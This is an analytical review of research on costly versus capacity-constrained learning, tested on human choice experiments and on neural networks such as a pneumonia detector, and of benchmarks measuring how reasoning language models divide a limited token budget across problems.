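bits of information about the state. In his 2003 version, the agent can use any information whose total stays below a fixed limit. This is an example of capacity-constrained learning, in which everything in a fixed set of learning strategies is free and everything else is unavailable. It is a special case of costly learning, with a cost of zero inside the set and infinity outside it.

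The two theories differ about the effect of a larger reward. If all the available information is free, the agent already uses the most helpful part of it when the reward is small, so a larger reward for the same task can't improve its accuracy. If information is costly, a larger reward can make more of it worth acquiring.

### Three conditions on observed choices

An observer can't see $Q$, but can record how often the agent takes each action in each state. Let $P_i(a,\omega)$ be those frequencies in problem $i$, and $u_i(a,\omega)$ the payoffs.

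Both theories imply *no improving action switches*. If the agent replaced action $a$ with some other action $b$ every time it took $a$, it must not do better:

$$\sum_\omega P_i(a,\omega)\,u_i(a,\omega)\ \ge\ \sum_\omega P_i(a,\omega)\,u_i(b,\omega)$$

The other conditions compare problems. Let

$$G_{ij}=\sum_a\max_b\sum_\omega P_j(a,\omega)\,u_i(b,\omega)$$

be the payoff the agent would get in problem $i$ from the information it used in problem $j$. Under capacity constraints, that information was also free in problem $i$, so for every pair of problems

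$$G_{ii}\ge G_{ij}$$

Together with the condition on actions, this is called *no improving switches*. Costly learning allows exceptions, because the information from problem $j$ might have been too expensive. It requires only *no improving attention cycles*, which means that for any sequence of $J$ problems

$$G_{11}+G_{22}+\dots+G_{JJ}\ \ge\ G_{12}+G_{23}+\dots+G_{J1}$$

Each piece of information appears once on each side, so the unknown costs cancel, as they did for the student dividing time between algebra and geometry. Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean proved in 2015 that if choices meet both this condition and the one on actions, some cost function explains the choices.

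### An example with 49 or 51 red balls

*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) applied these conditions to existing experiments with people. In one of them, 52 participants saw 100 balls and had to say whether 49 or 51 were red. The two counts were equally likely, and a correct answer earned a 5%, 40%, 70% or 95% chance of winning \$40.

Participants were right 67% of the time when the reward was 5 points and 71% when it was 40. By the formula above, their choices carried about 0.09 bits at the lower reward and 0.13 at the higher one. The table shows what each level of accuracy would be worth at each reward.

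| | Information used at 5 points | Information used at 40 points |
|---|---|---|
| Worth when the reward is 5 | 3.35 | 3.55 |
| Worth when the reward is 40 | 26.8 | 28.4 |

These choices violate the capacity condition, since participants could have earned 3.55 points instead of 3.35 on the low-reward problem by giving it as much attention as the high-reward one. The choices pass the cycle condition, because $3.35+28.4=31.75$ is more than $3.55+26.8=30.35$. The extra attention must have cost at least 0.20 points, or participants would have used it at the low reward, and at most 1.60, or they would not have used it at the high one. If the two accuracies had been swapped, the choices would have failed the cycle condition too, and no cost function could have explained them.

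The table below gives the results for all five tasks, with accuracy worked out from the published payoffs. For the last two tasks, it compares the lowest and highest quarters of rewards.

| Task | Accuracy at low reward | Accuracy at high reward | Capacity limit rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 or 51 red balls | 67% | 75% | Yes |
| Three or four correct equations out of seven | 83% | 84% | No |
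| More seven-sided or more nine-sided shapes | 63% | 68% | Yes |
| Counting 38 to 42 dots | 48% | 71% | Yes |
| Judging the size of an angle | 45% | 44% | No |

Counting again makes a count more reliable, but looking longer at an angle apparently doesn't help much, so a capacity limit describes the angle task well. The shapes and angles data also violate the cycle condition slightly. In the shapes task, for instance, accuracy fell from 69% at the second-highest reward to 68% at the highest, which chance could explain.

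### Retraining a pneumonia detector

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) ran the same kind of test on a neural network in *Modeling Machine Learning*. They used a version of CheXNeXt, a convolutional network (a common design for analyzing images) that detects disease in chest X-rays. Their data set had 112,120 X-rays, of which only 1.3% were labeled "pneumonia".

Instead of varying a reward, they varied how much the loss function penalized mistakes on the pneumonia cases. If $y$ is 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise, and $a$ is the network's score between 0 and 1, the loss is

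$$L_\beta(a,y)=-\beta\,y\log a-(1-\beta)(1-y)\log(1-a)$$

Caplin and colleagues trained hundreds of networks at each of three weights, with $\beta$ at 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, using about 1,800 hours of computing in total. The highest weight makes pneumonia cases count 99 times as much as other cases. The developers of an earlier version of the system chose a similar weight because pneumonia is so rare. Caplin and colleagues averaged the networks' scores on X-rays held out of training so that random differences between runs would not look like effects of the weights.

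A network trained this way should exaggerate. If the true chance of pneumonia is $\gamma$, the score that minimizes the expected loss is

$$a_\beta(\gamma)=\frac{\beta\gamma}{1-\beta-\gamma+2\beta\gamma}$$

With $\beta=0.99$, an X-ray with the average risk of 1.3% should get a score of about 57%. The actual scores followed this formula closely, so the network met the condition on actions. The researchers could then invert the formula to recover the risk implied by each score, and calculate how useful the information learned under one loss would be under another.

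The table gives the average losses, multiplied by 100. Lower is better, and only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Loss used for scoring | Trained with 0.7 | Trained with 0.9 | Trained with 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=0.7$ | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| $\beta=0.9$ | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| $\beta=0.99$ | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

Under capacity-constrained learning, the network trained on the loss used for evaluation should have the lowest loss in each row. This holds only in the first row. In the other two, training with $\beta=0.7$ and then adjusting the scores gave a lower loss, by less than 0.1% for $\beta=0.9$ and about 0.4% for $\beta=0.99$. Although these differences are small, Caplin and colleagues reject the capacity model with $p=0.001$ after correcting for the number of comparisons.

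This is also a lower bound on what the training procedure could achieve. Training with $\beta=0.7$ gives a lower loss at $\beta=0.99$ than training directly with $\beta=0.99$.

### How well costly learning fits

The estimates pass the cycle condition, but the weights 0.7 and 0.9 pass only narrowly. In hundred-thousandths of a unit of loss, using the 0.7 network's information would lower the 0.9 loss by 2.529, and using the 0.9 network's information would raise the 0.7 loss by 2.548. Exchanging them would therefore raise the total by only 0.019. For the weights 0.9 and 0.99, the margin is 5.475.

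That narrow margin probably explains why only 53% of the researchers' bootstrap samples, made by redrawing X-rays at random from the data, satisfied the condition exactly. Caplin and colleagues defend the power of their test by correctly noting that any reordering of what the networks learned would have failed. But swapping what the networks trained with 0.7 and 0.9 learned would have failed by the same 0.019, so the evidence for costly learning comes almost entirely from the network trained with 0.99.

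The same comparisons set bounds on the implied costs, as Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in the working-paper version of *Modeling Machine Learning*, explain. If each network made the best trade-off between loss and cost, then

$$K_m-K_n\le G_{mn}-G_{nn}+\big(G_{nn}-G_{mm}\big)=G_{mn}-G_{mm}$$

for every pair of weights $m$ and $n$, where $G$ now stands for a loss. Combining these inequalities gives the following ranges, again in hundred-thousandths of a unit of loss.

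| Extra cost of learning | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| With 0.7 instead of 0.9 | 2.529 | 2.548 |
| With 0.9 instead of 0.99 | 4.463 | 9.938 |
| With 0.7 instead of 0.99 | 6.993 | 12.467 |

So the networks behaved as if the more informative learning, at low weights, also had a higher cost. The width of the first range, 0.019, is the margin by which the data passed, so its narrowness is not a sign of precision. If the estimates had shifted by slightly more than that in the wrong direction, no cost would have fitted. The ranges also leave out sampling error.

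### What the implied cost might be

Caplin and colleagues call these quantities pseudo-costs because they need not correspond to time, energy or arithmetic. Training adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce the loss, without choosing among different ways of learning, but the result may look as if certain kinds of learning carried a penalty. The researchers compare this to implicit regularization, the idea that training methods tend to produce simple solutions even when the loss function contains no penalty for complexity.

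Computation could still be part of the explanation. The training program reduced its step size when progress stalled and used the loss on a separate set of X-rays to decide when to stop. Changing the loss function could therefore change how long a network trained. The researchers suggest comparing the implied costs with running time, energy use and the number of epochs (passes through the training data), but they do not report that comparison.

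*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation. Suppose pneumonia cases count 99 times as much in training as cases without pneumonia. An X-ray with a 50% chance of pneumonia should then score 99%, and one with an 80% chance should score 99.7%. These scores are so close that training barely rewards the network for learning to tell the two X-rays apart.

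Their experiments covered seven combinations of images and weights, with five training runs for each. In all seven, training without weights and adjusting the scores afterward gave a lower average weighted loss than training with the weights. The reduction was 7% for pneumonia, 27% for cats in one standard image collection and 15% for maple trees in another. These effects are much larger than those in the earlier X-ray study, perhaps because the researchers compared against completely unweighted training and did not average the scores of many networks.

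For pneumonia, unweighted training outperformed weighted training after every epoch in every run. Both methods reached their best results within the first ten epochs, so more training would not have closed the gap. This is evidence against the simplest version of the compute explanation, in which heavily weighted networks learn less only because their training stops too soon.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) connects the incentive to learn with the cost of learning. Weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, and early stopping both limit learning, but they don't scale with the loss weights as the penalty for mistakes does. Changing the loss weights can therefore change how much the network learns.

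Gans also shows that the direction of the effect depends on the overall scale of the weights. If the weights add up to one, his formula implies that for an X-ray with a 50% risk, the reward for a small gain in information is about 25 times smaller under a 99-to-1 loss than under an equally weighted one. Below a risk of 1%, the reward is larger under the 99-to-1 loss. Many chest X-rays have risks that low, so the flattened incentive may not fully explain the results of the pneumonia experiment.

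A harder test would be to multiply the whole 0.99 loss by ten. This would also multiply the benefit of the 0.7 network's information by ten, to about 50 hundred-thousandths. Under the bounds, the extra cost of this information is at most 12.5 hundred-thousandths, so a network with those costs would have to learn something different. But Adam, the rule that updated these networks' weights, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels the effect of scaling the loss. If the network learned the same thing at both scales, no fixed cost could explain all the results. The experiment couldn't test this because it kept the sum of the loss's weights at one.

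### Twenty lengths of training

In an earlier study, *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification* (2021), Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy did vary how long networks trained. They used five convolutional designs and CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten categories. For each design and each of three learning-rate schedules, they compared 20 networks, trained for 10 to 200 epochs in steps of 10. They then applied revealed-preference tests, which check whether any preferences could explain a set of choices.

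Every set of networks passed, but the test was much easier to pass than the one for pneumonia. Caplin and colleagues took the payoffs from the loss function and looked only for costs. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy looked for costs and payoffs together, and let each network have its own payoffs. With 20 networks and ten categories, they had 2,020 adjustable numbers to satisfy 2,180 inequalities. The networks also passed a stricter version with one set of payoffs for all 20, though by a margin about a twentieth as large on average.

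The recovered payoffs don't look like stable preferences. The networks weren't set up to favor trucks or ships, but under one learning-rate schedule, the simplest payoffs that fitted a design called VGG16 made a correct truck label worth about 119 times as much as a correct ship label. Under another schedule, the ship label was worth about 12 times as much as the truck label.

The fitted model predicted how accurate networks would be after training on images with new amounts of noise, with an error of at most 5.9 percentage points in every category. Each new amount was halfway between two that the researchers had already tested, so averaging the accuracies for those two might have worked as well.

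These networks' training compute varied twentyfold, so they could have been used to test the compute explanation. However, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy did not check whether the recovered cost, which they describe as an abstract stand-in for the resources spent on learning, rose with the number of epochs. Because they also left the payoffs free, a rising cost would have been weaker evidence than in an experiment with known payoffs.

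### Putting a price on training compute

A direct test would keep the payoffs known and give computation an explicit price:

1. Choose several loss weights and several prices per epoch, stated in units of loss.
2. Train many networks for each combination, and stop each one when another epoch is expected to reduce the loss on a validation set by less than the price.
3. Record the number of epochs, and test all the networks on images that played no part in training or stopping.
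4. Calculate the bounds on the implied costs, and check whether the price multiplied by the number of epochs falls inside them.

A second set of runs should give every network the same number of epochs. If the advantage of training on the "wrong" loss disappears, differences in training time probably caused it. If the advantage remains, something else must have caused it, such as the flattened incentive.

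No published study appears to have run this experiment. A partial test may need no new training, because the number of epochs could already vary in the pneumonia study. If that study's implied costs were proportional to the number of epochs, the bounds would require the number of epochs to fall 1.75 to 3.9 times as much between weights of 0.9 and 0.99 as between 0.7 and 0.9. For example, if the networks trained for an average of 12 epochs at a weight of 0.7 and 10 at 0.9, they must have averaged between 2.1 and 6.5 at 0.99. Training logs showing the same number of epochs at every weight, or more at higher weights, would rule out this explanation.

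## Testing whether reasoning models spend computation well

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The chain can range from ten tokens to ten thousand, so its length shows how much computation the model used on a problem. Researchers have compared that length with the time people take on the same problems, and checked whether the extra tokens improve the answers. A more demanding test gives a model several problems and a single computation budget to divide among them.

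### Reasoning length and human thinking time

In 2025, a group at MIT led by Evelina Fedorenko gave people and reasoning models seven types of problem, from arithmetic to puzzles about how one colored grid turns into another. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that the models wrote the most on the problems that took people longest. For DeepSeek-R1, de Varda (2025), a member of the group, gives an average correlation of 0.57 between people's time and the amount the model wrote within each type of problem, and a correlation of 0.97 between the averages for the seven types.

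A correlation of 0.57 means people's times account for about a third of the variation in reasoning length. The 0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks because it is based on only seven points, and the types of problem may differ in other ways, such as how much there is to read. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) addresses reading time directly. People chose between possible explanations, and their times correlated with the length of the item at 0.67. After the researchers removed the effect of length, the amount of reasoning by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b still clearly correlated with people's times. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) extends the comparison to dilemmas about content moderation.

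The correlation doesn't show that the extra tokens help. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied how much gpt-oss-120b reasoned on six of the MIT tasks, from no reasoning to high effort. Accuracy barely changed on five of them. The model also used about as many tokens to add two-digit numbers as to add one-digit numbers, although people took longer over the two-digit ones.

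Vankov and colleagues suggest that models are reproducing a pattern from the examples they learned from, in which harder problems came with longer solutions. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that changing a model's effort setting doesn't change how well its reasoning length matches human times, which fits that explanation. The MIT correlation still holds given both results. But using extra tokens is resource-rational only if the benefit justifies the computation, and there is no benefit if the tokens don't improve the answer.

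In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Han-yu Wang (2026) reanalyzed the MIT group's data to separate two behaviors that the correlation mixes together. A model may write more on harder problems and still persist on wrong attempts. On a given grid puzzle, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones. The models' failed attempts also contained more hedging, such as "wait" and "actually", than successful attempts of the same length. The contrast was less clear on a set of relational reasoning problems, where each model made only five to eight errors.

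Failed attempts can run longer than successful ones even if the models aren't wasting tokens on hopeless attempts. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of finding the answer in every 1,000 tokens and gives up after 10,000. All its failures then last 10,000 tokens, while its successes average about 3,800. Each extra 1,000 tokens is still worth using if a correct answer is worth more than 5,000 tokens. The data also contain only one attempt per model at each puzzle, so they can't show whether a single model writes more when it fails a puzzle than when it solves the same one. Wang proposes assigning token budgets at random and measuring whether accuracy rises with the budget, which would directly test the value of long attempts.

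### Changing strategy as a problem grows

A model can also save computation by choosing a method that needs less of it. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) tested this in *Are More Tokens Rational?* with a puzzle like finding which two switches on a panel control a lamp. The model must identify the switches from a record of trials and a known rule, for example that the lamp is on only if both switches are up.

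One natural method is to check each pair of switches in turn against all the trials. The other is to go through the trials in turn and eliminate the pairs that don't fit. With 3 switches there are only 3 pairs, but with 16 there are 120.

The researchers gave 3,000 such puzzles to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, and to two related models without built-in reasoning. A separate language model classified the method used in each solution. It agreed with human labels 86% of the time on a test set of 100. When puzzles had few switches, the models mostly checked pairs. They moved toward elimination as the number of switches grew.

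The exceptions were XOR, where the lamp is on if exactly one of the two switches is up, and its opposite, XNOR. DeepSeek's models moved toward elimination less on these rules than on the others, and Qwen's models almost never used it. Hu and colleagues explain this by saying that a single XOR trial doesn't narrow the search quickly. That is true for individual switches, but an XOR trial can still rule out many pairs. If 8 of 16 switches are up, a trial leaves about 60 of the 120 possible pairs under XOR, compared with about 77 under the "both up" rule, averaged over which pair is the real one.

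Elimination requires the model to keep track of more possibilities under XOR than under the "both up" rule. Under "both up", a lit lamp rules out all eight switches that are down, so the model needs to list only the remaining eight. An XOR trial never rules out an individual switch, so the model would have to list some 60 pairs. Avoiding elimination for XOR could therefore use fewer tokens, but Hu and colleagues did not measure how many tokens each method takes on the same puzzle.

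Puzzle size only modestly predicts which method the models choose. A regression on the number of pairs, the number of trials and their interaction had a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.16, where 0 means it predicts no better than the overall average. The number of pairs alone gave 0.147. The regression left out the type of rule, which clearly affected the choice, so the models' choices may be more systematic than these values indicate.

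Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges even though nobody rewarded the models for saving computation. Imitation is a simpler explanation. People who write out solutions tend to check every case when there are three and look for a shortcut when there are 120, and models are trained on many such solutions. The models without built-in reasoning made the same shift, as we would expect if all the models learned the habit from text. The researchers also mention that the length of the reasoning may reflect how poorly attention keeps track of intermediate results.

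The results show that models use sensible methods, but not whether they choose them to save computation or only by imitation. To test this, an evaluator could have a model solve the same puzzles with each method to find the puzzle size at which elimination starts to take less computation, then check whether the model switches at that size when it is free to use either. Telling the model that it has a tight token limit should change the size at which it switches if it chooses methods to save computation, and leave that size roughly the same if it is imitating.

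### What the extra tokens buy

A model overthinks when it keeps reasoning after the benefit stops justifying the extra tokens, so whether it overthinks depends on how much a correct answer is worth. *Exstill* (2026) gives DeepSeek's figures for V4.1 Flash, whose users can set its reasoning effort. Raising the setting from 25 to 100 increased the average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, but used about 2.5 times as many tokens. Each additional correct answer therefore took about as many extra tokens as 16 low-effort attempts, so the higher setting is worthwhile only if a correct answer is worth more than those tokens.

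The extra tokens would usually be worthwhile for hard engineering, but probably not for sorting email. Many of them were also wasted, since the net gain was about 9 problems in 100. A model that could predict which problems would benefit could get much of the improvement with far fewer tokens. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that raising the effort setting often improved accuracy only slightly. In the median run with reasoning turned on, 94.7% of the spending on generated tokens went to reasoning.

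Sometimes a different protocol does as well for much less. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared one full chain of thought with several short attempts that skipped it, on two sets of theorems where a program can check the proof:

| Theorem set | Solved with full reasoning | Solved with several short attempts | Saving in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F | 34.8% | 36.4% | 3.9-fold |
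| ProofNet | 5.5% | 6.9% | 4.1-fold |

On these theorems, a single long chain was not the best use of the tokens. The short attempts were scored by coverage, which counts a theorem as solved if any attempt proves it, so the saving depends on having a proof checker to find the correct attempt.

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that a chain of thought can lower a model's performance on tasks where deliberation also makes people do worse. *How AI agents search* found that when agents search for information, correct answers usually come with shorter, less repetitive searches, though the difference was small and didn't hold for every agent. This is weak evidence of overthinking, because harder questions also lead to longer searches.

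### Six problems and one budget

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how models allocate computation. It groups problems into sets of six, each with three easy, two medium and one hard problem. There are 50 sets each for mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning. Difficulty is the number of tokens three reference models wrote on a problem when they had no limit. The models being tested didn't see the difficulty labels.

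The test has four steps:

1. Let the model work on whole sets without a limit, and record its average use.
2. Give it the sets again with a shared budget of 20% or 80% of that amount.
3. Run every problem alone, five times at each of five budgets, from 5% to 80% of the same amount.
4. Calculate which division of the shared budget would have given the most correct answers, according to the single-problem runs.

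The last step is a knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items that fit within a limit. If $q_p(\ell)$ is the success rate of problem $p$ at funding level $\ell$, and $b(\ell)$ is the cost of that level, the reference score is

$$\max_{\ell_1,\dots,\ell_6}\ \sum_{p=1}^{6}q_p(\ell_p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{p=1}^{6}b(\ell_p)\le B$$

Each of the six problems can get one of the five levels or nothing, so there are $6^6$, or 46,656, possible divisions, and a computer can try them all.

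Wang and colleagues tested six leading models, both as plain text generators with a token budget and as agents with a command budget. That made 72 comparisons across models, subjects, settings and budgets. The reference beat the model in 71 of them. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which tied with the reference as an agent in mathematics on the smaller budget. The table shows the number of correct answers out of six, averaged over the three subjects, for the runs without tools.

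| Model | Model's own division, 20% | Reference, 20% | Model's own division, 80% | Reference, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.99 | 3.69 | 3.30 | 4.78 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.57 | 3.57 | 3.86 | 5.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.38 | 2.82 | 2.05 | 3.33 |
| Hy-3 | 1.72 | 2.92 | 3.28 | 4.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.58 | 1.50 | 2.23 | 2.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.07 | 3.10 | 3.13 | 4.20 |

The average gap is 1.16 correct answers per set. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 ran with reasoning turned off, so their rows show results for ordinary answers. GPT-5.5's smaller budget in abstract reasoning was only 36 tokens for all six problems combined.

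The agent runs provide less evidence about how models divide their thinking, because the budget counted only commands that compute something, such as running a Python program, and not written reasoning. In mathematics and abstract reasoning, the smaller budget was one to three commands for the whole set.

When the researchers showed two of the models all six problems but asked for only one, with a generous budget, accuracy was on average 1.1 percentage points lower than when the problem appeared alone, so the presence of the other five problems doesn't explain the gap.

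### Why the reference is too generous

The reference uses success rates that nobody could know before spending the budget. Suppose the budget covers one full attempt, and each of two problems has an independent 50% chance of being solvable with it. Even a perfectly rational agent will succeed only half the time if it can't tell which problems are solvable. A division of the budget chosen afterward succeeds whenever at least one problem is solvable, which is 75% of the time, so the agent falls a third short of the reference.

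The reference also benefits from luck in the single-problem runs. If the true success rate is 50% at two levels within the budget, the better of the two rates observed in five runs each will average 62%, and the calculation tends to choose that one. The reference may also be too low, because it can use only five levels of computation and a finer division might do better. Wang and colleagues therefore describe it as a diagnostic, not a theoretical upper bound.

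Some of the published scores also need checking. The lowest allocation is a quarter of the smaller budget, so the reference could allocate computation to at most four problems. But three of its 18 scores without tools on that budget are above four, and the highest is 4.30.

Wang and colleagues also compared the models with an equal split of the budget, which gives each problem a sixth. With 80% of their unrestricted use and no tools, three of the six models did worse than the equal split according to the paper's abstract, and four according to its results section, which names DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8. The comparison heavily favors the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved if any of 25 single runs succeeded using no more than a sixth of the budget, while the models' own scores are averages over runs. If each single run had a 10% chance of succeeding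 within that limit, the problem would count as solved 93% of the time. A fair comparison would score the equal split by the average success rate of single runs at a sixth of the budget.

### Better rules that need no hindsight

Rules that the researchers actually ran provide stronger evidence of poor allocation. One rule required an agent to use a command on every problem before using a second command on any of them. It did not use answers, difficulty labels or success rates. On programming sets with the smaller budget, the rule raised the average score of three models from 1.87 to 2.86 correct answers out of six. All three models improved, so these agents were not bounded-optimal.

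In mathematics and abstract reasoning, the same rule lowered four of the six scores. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference from programming to feedback, because compiling and testing a program shows whether it is worth more work. The size of the budget may matter as much. These models had seven or eight commands in programming, enough to try all six problems, but only two or three in the other subjects. With so few commands, the rule could only forbid a second command on the same problem.

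The order of the problems also affected the results, although the researchers had shuffled them. Without tools, every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first, at both budgets. On the smaller budget, the first problem took between 21% and 53% of the output, when an equal share would have been 17%. Working in order can be reasonable when the problems all look alike, because finishing a few is better than starting them all. But these problems differed greatly in length, and the reference favored the easy ones for every model.

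Ten annotators read all 18,000 runs and gave one main cause for each problem that the model missed but the reference would have solved. On the smaller budget, four models missed these problems most often because they had spent the budget on others. This accounted for 95% of Hy-3's misses, 66% of GPT-5.5's, 59% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 42% of GLM-5.2's. Qwen3.7-Max most often started a problem too late, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro most often failed to submit a finished answer properly.

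With the larger budget, four models missed problems most often because they stopped too early. They made partial progress on a problem they had solved when it appeared alone, then left it without submitting an answer. This explained 67% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's misses, 55% of GPT-5.5's, and 38% each for GLM-5.2 and Hy-3. Only one person read each run, so it is unclear how often two annotators would have agreed on the cause.

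In one run, DeepSeek-Chat, an additional model in the study, had ten commands for six programming problems and used all ten on one of them, fixing one error after another without solving it. It had solved four of the other five in separate runs with two commands each. Avoiding hard problems would not have helped, because the one it got stuck on was easy. It needed to switch problems once its next command was likely to gain more elsewhere.

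### Sensible effort on each problem, poor division of the total

A model can match its effort to difficulty perfectly and still divide a limited budget badly. Suppose six problems need 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 and 9 thousand tokens, and a model solves each with exactly the tokens it needs, using 18,000 in total. With 20% of that, or 3,600 tokens, the best division solves the three easiest problems. If the model instead cuts its effort on every problem to a fifth, it solves none, although its effort still correlates perfectly with difficulty. It also solves none if it works through the problems in order and the hardest comes first.

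The length comparisons with people can't detect this failure, because they cover one problem at a time with no shared limit. When problems share a limit, the value of a token depends on what it could achieve on the other problems. In the earlier example of two problems and 8 units of compute, an agent would divide the units best by continuing on each problem as long as the next unit added more successes than a fixed threshold. Any threshold between 0.066 and 0.082 successes per unit would work. With only 2 units, the threshold would have to be between 0.20 and 0.25. An agent that keeps using the lower threshold will then use too much compute on whichever problem it meets first.

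Training rewards that subtract a fixed penalty for each token, such as the Rational Metareasoning reward described earlier, teach a model how long to think at only one penalty size. The model may learn to stop at the right point for that penalty, but then think too long when the budget is tight or stop too soon when it is generous. To divide budgets well, it would have to practice with budgets of different sizes and learn to adjust the penalty to the number of tokens and problems remaining.

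Most existing methods adjust the computation within a single problem. AdaCoT, for example, uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to write a chain of thought. Wang and colleagues describe one exception, a 2026 method called CLEAR, which divides tokens among several queries using a price set outside the language model and a separate model that estimates how much each query would gain. They propose training language models to control when they continue, switch or stop under a shared budget, but leave that experiment to future work.
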